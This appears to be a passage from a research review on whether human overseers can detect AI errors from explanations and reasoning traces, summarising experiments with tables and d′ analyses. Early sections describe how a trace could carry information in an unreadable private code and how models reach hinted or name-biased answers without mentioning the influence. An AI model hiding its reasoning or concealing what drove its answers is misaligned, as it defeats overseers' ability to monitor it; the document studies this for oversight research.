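In a later paper, *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe how a trace can help to produce an answer without explaining it. They imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, this person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out any work they had done in their head. A language model is in a similar position, because only the text so far carries information from one word to the next.

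The other example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that calculates each number from the earlier ones needs the first five to get 42, but the list does not contain the formula. The program could even add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads them back. A reader would then see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and not know that each number was ten too high. A trace can therefore be useful without being readable, but this does not show that current models use codes of this kind, and nothing in the sprint example suggests one.

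### Mistakes that researchers insert

Readers can look for false steps without knowing which sentences the model relied on. Researchers test how well readers do this by inserting a mistake into sound reasoning and seeing who notices. The researchers know exactly where the mistake is, so a reader who misses it has failed either to extract the information or to recognise the fault. They can also vary the type of mistake, the tone or the layout while keeping everything else the same.

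We can learn about readers from these experiments, but little about faithfulness. The inserted mistake played no part in producing the model's answer, so adding it makes the reasoning less faithful, and the researchers usually don't know how faithful it was to begin with. A reader who spots the mistake has found a fault in the text that may be unrelated to any fault in the model, and could catch every inserted mistake yet still accept a trace that hides the real reason for an answer. Inserted mistakes may also be easier to find than real ones. A model that gets a dose wrong will use the wrong figure consistently from then on, whereas an inserted figure may contradict the lines around it.

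*Critical or Compliant?* tested whether 800 people could find mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each person saw one social situation, described in an image and a short text, along with the model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some people read sound reasoning, while others read a version with a necessary step missing, a contradiction, or a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text. The researchers also varied the verdict, so that half matched the scenario's label in the original dataset and half contradicted it. The table shows how many people reported an error.

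| Reasoning | All verdicts | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Across all verdicts, readers were worse at detecting missing steps (d′ of 0.75) than contradictions (about 1.5) or invented details (about 1.4). Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, whereas noticing a missing step requires the reader to think of what should be there. Some readers who didn't flag a missing step may have thought it too obvious to need stating, which would not always be a failure.

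Missing steps are also the flaw readers are most likely to encounter. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 check the ordinary reasoning of six models, it found more missing steps than contradictions or invented details. Like people, AI checkers have trouble spotting missing steps. When asked the same question as the participants, six models caught 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions.

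An AI checker's performance depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. It caught 31% of the missing steps when asked only to look for errors. Giving it definitions of the three types of error increased this to 79% without causing more false alarms. When the researchers told it to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Definitions might also help people, but the experiment did not test this.

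### Agreement and tone

The last two columns of the table show how much the verdict mattered. People mostly agreed with verdicts that matched the label and disagreed with the others. For sound reasoning, their average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 when the verdict matched and 2.5 when it didn't. Verdicts that contradicted the label mainly made people more suspicious. People flagged every type of mistake more often, but they also flagged sound reasoning almost seven times as often. Calculated from the table, d′ fell from 1.9 to 1.5 for contradictions and from 1.3 to 0.6 for missing steps. Each percentage comes from only about 100 people, so these values are rough, but they give no sign that these verdicts made anyone better at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

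Not all of the 27% are clear false alarms. Some of that suspicion may have been reasonable, because people who think a moral verdict is wrong can fairly suspect the argument for it, even if they can't identify a bad step.

The researchers emphasise a correlation of −0.29 between agreeing with the verdict and reporting an error. The correlation is weak, and the influence may run in both directions. Participants looked for errors before they rated their agreement, so finding one could have made them agree less. The table is better evidence because the researchers decided which verdict each person saw.

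People are least likely to object to bad reasoning when its conclusion seems right, so an overseer will miss many cases where bad reasoning leads to a right answer. When the verdict matched the label, about half of the participants overlooked an outright contradiction or an invented detail, and more than two-thirds overlooked a missing step.

The researchers also changed the tone of the reasoning by swapping in words like "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "clear". People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and trust in the model barely changed.

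The paper describes this as confidence suppressing error detection, but another explanation is possible. Readers flagged the three types of flawed reasoning 58% of the time on average, so the averages of 40% to 50% must also include sound reasoning. A confident tone may have reduced both false alarms and catches, as the reassuring explanation did in the invented example at the start. However, the researchers found the largest effect for missing steps, where readers had the least information to judge by.

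### Influences that leave no gap

An unfaithful explanation often omits something that influenced the model, such as race and gender in the bail experiment or a planted hint in a reasoning trace. If people are worst at noticing omissions, they should be poor at noticing this kind of unfaithfulness. This is an inference, because participants in *Critical or Compliant?* looked for missing steps, not concealed influences.

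A concealed influence, such as a hint, is probably harder to notice than a missing step. A careful reader can find the gap that a missing step leaves in an argument, but a model can write a complete argument for the answer that a hint suggested.

To find out how this happens, Macar and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a small reasoning model became at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer when the prompt included a hint that a professor favoured it. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They gave the first sentence of the trace to the same model without the hint and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

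The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the professor's answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check something. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. A reader could not notice this from a single trace, because they would not know how often the model would have written "wait" without the hint.

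In these cases the professor was wrong, so the argument must have contained a flaw, and a reader who knew the subject might have found it. When a decision is a matter of judgement, there may be no false statement to find. Macar and colleagues also had a model decide whether to interview job candidates whose names suggested their gender and ethnicity. The names affected which considerations the model raised, although models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in reasoning of this kind. A common reason for rejection was that the candidate was overqualified. A reader could check that claim against the CV and find it fair, but would have no way of knowing whether the model would have said the same about someone with a different name.

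### Plain steps, plans and diagrams

If readers lose information during extraction, a clearer layout might help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, including a plain series of steps and a plan followed by a solution. They chose problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format and inserted a single mistake into some of the solutions. Fifty students then said which step was wrong, or that there was no error.

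| Format | Preferred by | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Mistake located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several attempts | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
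| Series of sub-questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Template from earlier problems | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

The last column covers only the responses that named a particular step in a flawed solution. (The remaining five students saw no difference between the formats.)

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans but check plain steps more accurately. The preference is slight, at 13 students to 11. Students flagged nearly all the flawed solutions in both formats. The number of false alarms, or sound solutions flagged as flawed, differed by only three responses, which could easily be chance. Students could tell flawed solutions from sound ones about equally well in both formats, with a d′ of about 2.8 for plain steps and 2.6 for plans.

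Students did differ between the formats in how well they located the mistake. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few responses, but it is based on just six flawed solutions in each format. It may also be a result of the scoring. A mistake in a plan can reappear when the model carries out the plan, and a student who pointed to the second appearance would have understood the problem but received no credit.

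Comparisons with the other formats are less reliable. The problems came from three collections of arithmetic, logic and factual questions. For the factual questions, the researchers inserted mistakes into only two of the six formats, sub-questions and templates. The template's low score may therefore reflect the factual questions more than the template. The comparison between plain steps and plans avoids this problem, because neither format had mistakes in the factual questions.

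The design probably also made mistakes easier to notice. Each student saw one problem in all six formats, with some solutions sound and others flawed, so students could spot a mistake by comparing solutions. This may partly explain why they flagged more than 90% of flawed solutions in every format, far more than people did in the moral scenarios, where each person read only one piece of reasoning.

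*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that more structured explanations helped people find mistakes. In the experiment, 125 students each checked ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake, each of a different type, and students had to identify the faulty step. For example, one problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 50, but a solution that treated each tile as a foot across would give 200.

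| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. The groups with better scores could have just been more suspicious. The second column is stronger evidence, since suspicion alone isn't enough to identify which step is wrong.

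Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem in a different way for each format, so the content and length of the reasoning changed along with its structure, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed only how students saw it. Their interactive versions showed a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour, and most revealed one step at a time. These features probably account for much of the benefit, because the share of faulty steps that students located was 13 percentage points higher with interactive text than with plain text, and the differences between the three interactive formats were not statistically significant. Greater faithfulness cannot explain any of the improvement, since every group read the same reasoning.

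## Judging whether an answer is wrong when it comes with an explanation

In practice, an overseer must catch mistakes the model made itself, not ones that researchers inserted. Several experiments have shown people real answers, some right and some wrong, and varied what accompanied them. In most of these experiments, people became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. In some, people also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly when they had something they could check.

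These experiments test extraction, recognition and action together. When someone accepts a wrong answer, the result seldom reveals which of the three failed.

### Exam problems that readers cannot solve

Someone who can solve a problem can check the model's answer without reading an explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, therefore looked for people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. They recruited high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a fixed fee plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

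There were five groups of 25 people, who saw:

- the answer only
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that the answer was right
- the answer and DeepSeek-V3's arguments both for and against it

The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

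| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so the problems were suitably hard. People in all four of the other groups did better.

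People who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. If traces had only made people readier to accept answers, d′ would have stayed at 0.16, and people who accepted 75% of the right answers would have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones instead of 54%. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, though they raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

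Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations increased "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with a trace, 43.9% with a one-sided explanation and 40.9% with arguments for and against. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high answer-only figure and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge.

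There is still reason to worry about relying on traces to catch errors, because people flagged 46% of the wrong answers with or without one. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 40% of right answers to 25%.

These comparisons are imprecise because each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements. People accepted more right answers when they saw a trace, and that rise is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. The rise in d′ from 0.16 to 0.57 is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. Each person also made several of the judgements, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than these standard errors imply. The experiment does not establish that traces improve discrimination, but it also does not support the claim that they only persuade.

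### Helpfulness and familiarity

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. This is nearly the reverse of the order we would expect from faithfulness, because R1 wrote the trace while working out its answer and a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards.

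"Helpful" seems mostly to have meant "convincing". The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts for traces:

| Participants' view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

Participants accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, when they found its trace helpful. When they didn't, they rejected most of the wrong answers but also nearly half of the right ones. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer. Either way, a developer who asked users which explanations helped, and chose on that basis, would choose the one-sided explanation, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

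Before seeing each answer, participants also said how well they could handle the problem. The next table shows how often they then judged the answer correctly.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
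| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation, though few judgements can belong in this column because the researchers chose problems that participants would find too hard. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against an answer to people who doubt they can solve the problem, which fits the middle column. Among people who could not solve the problem, those who saw the trace did slightly better, and a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong (43.9% against 45.9%). These differences are too small to support advice about which explanation suits which reader. The clearest pattern is that, whatever they read, people who could not solve a problem judged its answer little better than chance.

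### Arguments for and against an answer

According to Palod and colleagues, only the arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But d′, which measures that ability, was no higher for the arguments (0.54) than for traces (0.57). The arguments stood out because people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers (46.9%) than people who saw only the answer (54.2%). With so few judgements, that seven-point difference is about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about a third of the time.

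An earlier experiment gives a better idea of what two-sided explanations do. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either an explanation from ChatGPT, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, or the passages together with the explanation. ChatGPT's ordinary explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

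The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. The d′ calculation counts agreement with that verdict as acceptance, even for groups that did not see it.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
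| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

People who read the ordinary explanation did very well when ChatGPT was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. People who read arguments for both sides followed ChatGPT less often in both cases, so they made better decisions when it was wrong and worse ones when it was right. Because d′ hardly changed, the second argument seems to have made ChatGPT less persuasive in this experiment without helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

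Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with the ordinary explanation, arguments for both sides lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong. At those rates, two-sided explanations lead to more correct decisions only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. For the exam problems, the same calculation comparing arguments for and against with the one-sided explanation gives a threshold of about 64%. Palod and colleagues' participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which favoured the two-sided format. With a model that is usually right, that format would mostly lead people to reject correct answers.

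According to written comments collected by Si and colleagues, people chose whichever argument seemed stronger in 41.8% of cases. That can fail when the model invents a fact to support the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated this rank, while its opposing argument gave the correct one, fifth. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which rank was invented.

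In another 26.9% of cases, both arguments supported the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, or conceded the point while claiming to defend it, and readers took this as a sign of the right answer. That sign would be less useful with a model that can argue well for any position, so the 2023 ChatGPT results for two-sided explanations may not carry over to current models.

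### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the effect of an explanation can differ a great deal between tasks. In their first study, 27 students chose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their choice each time. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence stayed level when they saw the answer and rose only when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not improve their average accuracy.

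The second study split 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw a model's answers, six of them right and four wrong. The main measure of error detection was the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. It was 16.2% for people who saw written explanations and 37.5% for people who saw the model's probability for each option. In the revised version of the paper, the differences in recovery rate between the four groups that saw the model's answers are not statistically significant (p = .055).

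The contrast would be hard to interpret even if it were significant. One group saw answers and written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the other saw answers and probabilities from a specialised network called DCNet. The researchers chose puzzles for each group so that its model would get four of the ten wrong. The groups saw different mistakes, and Claude's may have been harder to correct. Recovery also understates how often people detected an error, because someone can realise that the model's choice is wrong and still pick another wrong panel from the eight options. The puzzles were hard enough that students who worked alone got only 24.6% of them right.

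A third study, with 80 students, used multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. GPT-5 again got six of the ten questions right. Written explanations did much better in this study.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
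| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw GPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Persuasion alone cannot produce both effects. They were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. The paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so the significance of the recovery result is unclear. But the 20-point gain over seeing the answer alone is about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the responses as independent, so it is unlikely to be chance.

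Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into shapes. The prompts also differed. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice for the puzzles, but asked GPT-5 to comment on each of the four LSAT options in one or two sentences. People could therefore compare the model's case for its choice with its comments on the other options, much as they could with arguments for and against. The comments may also have helped students understand difficult questions, especially if their English was weak, which the researchers did not test. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the task, the model and the kind of explanation all changed together.

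Even people in the best group left more than half of GPT-5's mistakes uncorrected. The probabilities helped little on this task because GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

### Sources and contradictions

An overseer could check an answer against something outside the model instead of a second argument. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people who answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither, and each participant saw every combination.

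| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

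Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The rise in d′ was about one standard error and could easily be chance. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and d′ rose by about three standard errors. This is one of the clearest improvements in discrimination in any of these experiments, and the sources contained no information about how Theta reached its answers. When the researchers added an explanation to the sources, people again accepted more of the wrong answers, 76.9% compared with 68.2% for sources alone.

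Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. If a model cited pages that didn't support its answer, people might find it more credible without scrutinizing it more. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern with Wikipedia passages. People who read only the passages were right about 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 43% for those who also read ChatGPT's explanation, though the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

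Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

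In the fact-checking experiment, people most often caught ChatGPT's mistakes by noticing contradictions. When ChatGPT was wrong and people who saw only its explanation still made the right decision, 40.7% of the reasons they gave mentioned a contradiction. One explanation rejected as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, and then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. But contradictions offer limited protection. Checking the figures in the Brazil example takes one division, yet around seven in ten people still accepted answers with contradictions of this kind.

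### Recommendations that are hard to check

The LSAT explanations and the sources gave people something to verify. In other tasks, an explanation can be sensible and contain no mistakes even though the answer is wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to use a short table of facts to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. GPT-4o's predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

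Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions had risen at least as much as agreement with right ones, which explains why following a fairly accurate model more often did not make people more accurate.

The extremely persuasive explanations did not lead to more agreement than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious. Participants beat the model's accuracy less often when they read either persuasive style (22.5% and 23.8% of cases) than when they saw the prediction alone (30.0%) or with a neutral explanation (31.2%), though these differences could be due to chance.

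One would expect explanations in this task to persuade people without helping them separate right predictions from wrong ones. A student who studies little and has often failed before will probably fail again, and an explanation based on this pattern is sound even if the student went on to pass. The explanation repeats facts that readers can already see in the table, so it gives them no new way to spot a wrong prediction.

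*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition. They worked either without AI help, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Some criteria were objective and others were matters of judgement, so decisions that can be checked can be compared with decisions that can't within one task.

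Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without a rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those working alone. They followed GPT-4 12 points more often on subjective criteria when it gave a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. This is consistent with people relying on an explanation most when they cannot check the recommendation independently. Screeners also overruled GPT-4's objective reasons for failing an entry more often when they clicked more on its recommendations, although doubt may have led them to click rather than the reverse.

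More agreement with GPT-4 would be welcome if its judgement was good. Later versions of the study compare screeners' decisions with a measure of quality. One of these, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that screeners did better with either kind of help than alone, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which rationales made people particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, so screeners turned away more entries that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. These "errors" are disagreements with the experts' judgement, not mistakes in the way a wrong exam answer is.

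### Whether the explanations reported the models' reasons

None of these experiments measured whether each explanation was faithful, and several used explanations that could not have been. Kim and colleagues produced Theta's explanations by telling ChatGPT that an answer was correct and asking why, even when the answer was wrong. ChatGPT therefore wrote the explanation about Brazil to justify a false answer it had been given, which may be why true population figures appeared beside a false conclusion. The researchers state that they make no assumption about faithfulness, and they define an explanation as a case for the answer.

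In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its responses, at least in some cases, as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

The effects of two-sided explanations can't come from faithfulness either, at least not in the usual sense. At least one of the two arguments supports a conclusion the model did not reach, so that argument can't be the reason for the model's answer. If such explanations help, they do so by giving the reader a counterargument. A person or a different model could write one just as well, and in the exam experiment a different model wrote it.

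Only two kinds of explanation in these experiments came from the process that produced the answer. One was a heatmap for the visual puzzles, which Cohen and colleagues made by covering parts of each image and recording how much DCNet's score for its answer changed. People who saw the heatmaps were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only a model's answer. The other was R1's reasoning trace, which had the highest d′ of the five formats in the exam experiment. Faithfulness may not be the reason, because the trace was also much longer than the other explanations and included intermediate steps that they left out. Its d′ was also only 0.13 higher than the one-sided explanation's, a difference of about half a standard error.

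The exam experiment could be extended to test faithfulness more directly. Researchers could give R1 problems with planted hints, some towards a wrong answer and some towards the right one. For each hinted answer, they would keep a pair of traces that reach it, one that mentions the hint and one that doesn't. If people rejected more wrong answers when the trace mentioned the hint, but not more right answers, then mentioning the hint would have helped them tell wrong answers from right ones, rather than just making them more suspicious.

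## Reading effort, explanation length and the cost of checking

When Kim and colleagues attached source links to an AI's answers, most participants never opened one, although half the answers were wrong. Opening and reading a source takes time, and so does following an explanation. If a more faithful explanation is also longer or harder to follow, readers may skip the part that would expose the model's mistake.

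### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. An overseer can trust the model, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the model's answer. People weigh the effort of each option against its likely reward, though not always consciously, and check only when the explanation makes checking easy enough.

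Suppose an overseer earns $5 for each correct decision and counts each minute of effort as a 20-cent cost. The model is right 80% of the time. Doing the task alone takes ten minutes and always gives the right answer. By checking the explanation, the overseer catches every mistake, and then does those tasks alone.

| Strategy | Average minutes | Correct decisions | Reward minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
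| Trust the model | 0 | 80% | $4.00 |
| Do the task alone | 10 | 100% | $3.00 |
| Check an explanation that takes 1 minute | 3 | 100% | $4.40 |
| Check an explanation that takes 6 minutes | 8 | 100% | $3.40 |

The overseer earns the most by checking the short explanation. If only the long one is available, trusting the model earns more than checking, even though one in five of the model's answers is wrong. If a correct decision earned $10, checking the long explanation would earn more than trusting the model ($8.40 against $8.00).

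More generally, checking beats trusting when the time it takes, t, is below a limit:

t < d × e × (B/c − T)

Here e is the model's error rate, d is the share of errors the reader catches by checking, B is the reward for a correct decision, c is the cost of a minute, and T is the time it takes to do the task alone. The formula ignores false alarms. In the example, the limit is 1 × 0.2 × (25 − 10), or three minutes. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 45 seconds, so checking becomes harder to justify as models improve.

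Faithfulness can raise d, but it may also raise t. For example, one explanation might take a minute to read and let the overseer catch 40% of the errors, while a more faithful one takes three minutes and lets the overseer catch 80%. The limits are 1.2 minutes for the first and 2.4 minutes for the second, so an overseer who cared only about these payoffs would read the first and skip the second. The overseer's employer might prefer that the second be read, since a bank or hospital can lose far more from an error than the overseer does.

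Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in a maze task with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, this route passed through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no detectable difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people could easily solve alone. In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium mazes (25 by 25) but did not find one. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the route in large mazes also made more correct decisions overall. Since the AI was usually right, greater suspicion alone would probably have lowered their accuracy.

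The researchers then gave other participants the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". These people accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no route. The directions contained enough information to catch every error, but took more effort to follow. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue after the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

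When 114 people worked on large mazes, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. Highlighting the route reduced it more than twice as much on the scale of the study's statistical model (2.47 against 0.93).

The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up to get an explanation. It offered them 100 credits for working with the AI's suggestion alone. In medium mazes, they gave up 18.6 credits more (a little under two cents per maze) for a highlighted route than for written directions.

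Mazes are unusually favourable to explanations. Every wrong route crossed a wall, so people could easily recognise the error once they saw it. The researchers also drew the routes themselves, so there was no real model whose reasons a route could misreport. The experiments show that the effort needed to extract information from an explanation affects how many errors people catch. They don't test whether a faithful explanation helps people more than an unfaithful one that is equally easy to check.

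### Whether the reader can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, as they could check a route through a maze. Checking a route is much easier than finding one. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, which may take exponentially long to solve, though a proposed solution is quick to check.

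They give two examples in which the explanation is a highlighted passage of text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can accept the answer after reading that sentence. In the other, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights a line in which the reviewer was "wowed" by the special effects. That line may be what led the AI to its label, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to learn this, and by then could judge the review without the AI.

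To support the claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone. Together they did better in all five results where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

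This pattern is striking, but it could reflect bias in how Fok and Weld classified the explanations, since the results were already public. The standard is also demanding. If an AI is far more accurate than people, an explanation could help them catch many of its mistakes and still leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

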